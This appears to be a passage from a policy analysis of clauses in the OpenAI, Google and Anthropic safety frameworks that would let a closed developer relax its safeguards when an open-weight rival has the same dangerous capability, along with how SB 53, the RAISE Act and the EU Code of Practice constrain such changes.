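Suppose an open-weight model can give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, a capability OpenAI rates as "High". Anyone with some technical skill can remove the model's refusals. Suppose also that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell a closed model with the same capability, protected by filters and monitoring.

OpenAI could download the open model, run its own biology tests and confirm that the model's refusals can be removed. It would then need to estimate how many of the people it now blocks could use that model. If the model needs a rack of expensive chips and the companies hosting it screen requests, few novices could use it, so lowering ChatGPT's protections would raise the overall risk and the clause would forbid it. If the model runs on an ordinary computer, OpenAI might conclude that its own safeguards prevent little.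 It could then announce that it was dropping some of its monitoring, for example, while keeping its refusals. ChatGPT would still have more protection than the open model.

Google would prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The open model would lower Google's estimate of the risk that its own launch adds, so its governance body could approve weaker safeguards. The body could also accept weaker security, because a thief would gain little by stealing an ability that is already publicly available.

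Anthropic would have to keep its protections after the competitor's release, because its plan for this kind of weapon is to maintain or improve ASL-3 regardless of what others do. To lower them, it would need the board to approve a policy change in consultation with the trust, and it would have to publish the new version no later than the day it took effect.

OpenAI's conditions would be much harder to meet if the rival with the same dangerous model kept it closed. OpenAI could send the model requests and see which it refused, but it could not see whether the rival was monitoring accounts, banning users or alerting the police, so it could hardly confirm rigorously that those safeguards were missing. The rival could also add them the next week. With open weights, whoever runs a copy controls the safeguards, and Google's framework says that releasing weights may allow people to remove any that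 the developer trained in.

UK AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack skills. If that lag holds and open developers add no lasting safeguards, the clause might give a closed developer grounds to reconsider its protections within months of introducing them. The developer would still have to show that lowering them did little harm, but its framework could make otherwise permanent safeguards temporary.

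### Use of the clauses so far

OpenAI's published changes in August and September 2026 made its safeguards stricter, which is the opposite of what the clause permits. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and required more monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the "Critical" rating also meant Astra needed stronger safeguards for its release. Strong open models such as Kimi K3 were available when OpenAI made these changes.

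OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, but a rival could influence its ordinary safeguard decisions without the public knowing. Google could likewise give weight to an unprotected open model in an internal assessment without saying so. A lack of announcements would therefore be weak evidence that rivals had not affected safeguards.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

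This provision governs how a company changes its framework but leaves it largely free to decide what to change. A developer could justify a change by citing a rival's unprotected model, and users might not learn of the change for a month. If the framework already lets the developer take rivals into account, the developer may not have to amend it, because using that rule would count as following the framework.

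Which document a company treats as its legal framework therefore matters. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no adjustment clause. If OpenAI lowered safeguards under its *Preparedness Framework*, it would still have to keep the legal framework's promise to withhold a model whose remaining risk is too high. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Google does not appear to have one, so its legal framework probably includes its rules on rivals' models.

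SB 53 partly rejects the marginal-harm argument in its definition of catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the definition excludes information from a model if people can get much the same information from a public source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or website, but not a rival's open model, to show that information falls outside the definition.

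The law is weaker on enforcement. The advocacy group ARI notes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law may also not cover the open models that give closed developers an excuse to lower their safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models as of October 2025 fell below the law's computing threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to jailbreak than similar closed models.

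New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026, legislators amended it to resemble California's law, replacing the required "safety and security protocol" with a published framework (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before the amendment passed, said it would give companies the same 30 days as California's law to publish a material change to the framework and its justification. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

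Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers have to keep reassessing the risks they have accepted. To comply, OpenAI has committed to reviewing its legal framework at least once a year and publishing the reasons for material changes within 30 days. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. If OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards because a closed rival had none, that reasoning could fail if the rival added some. An open developer could not add safeguards to copies that people already have.
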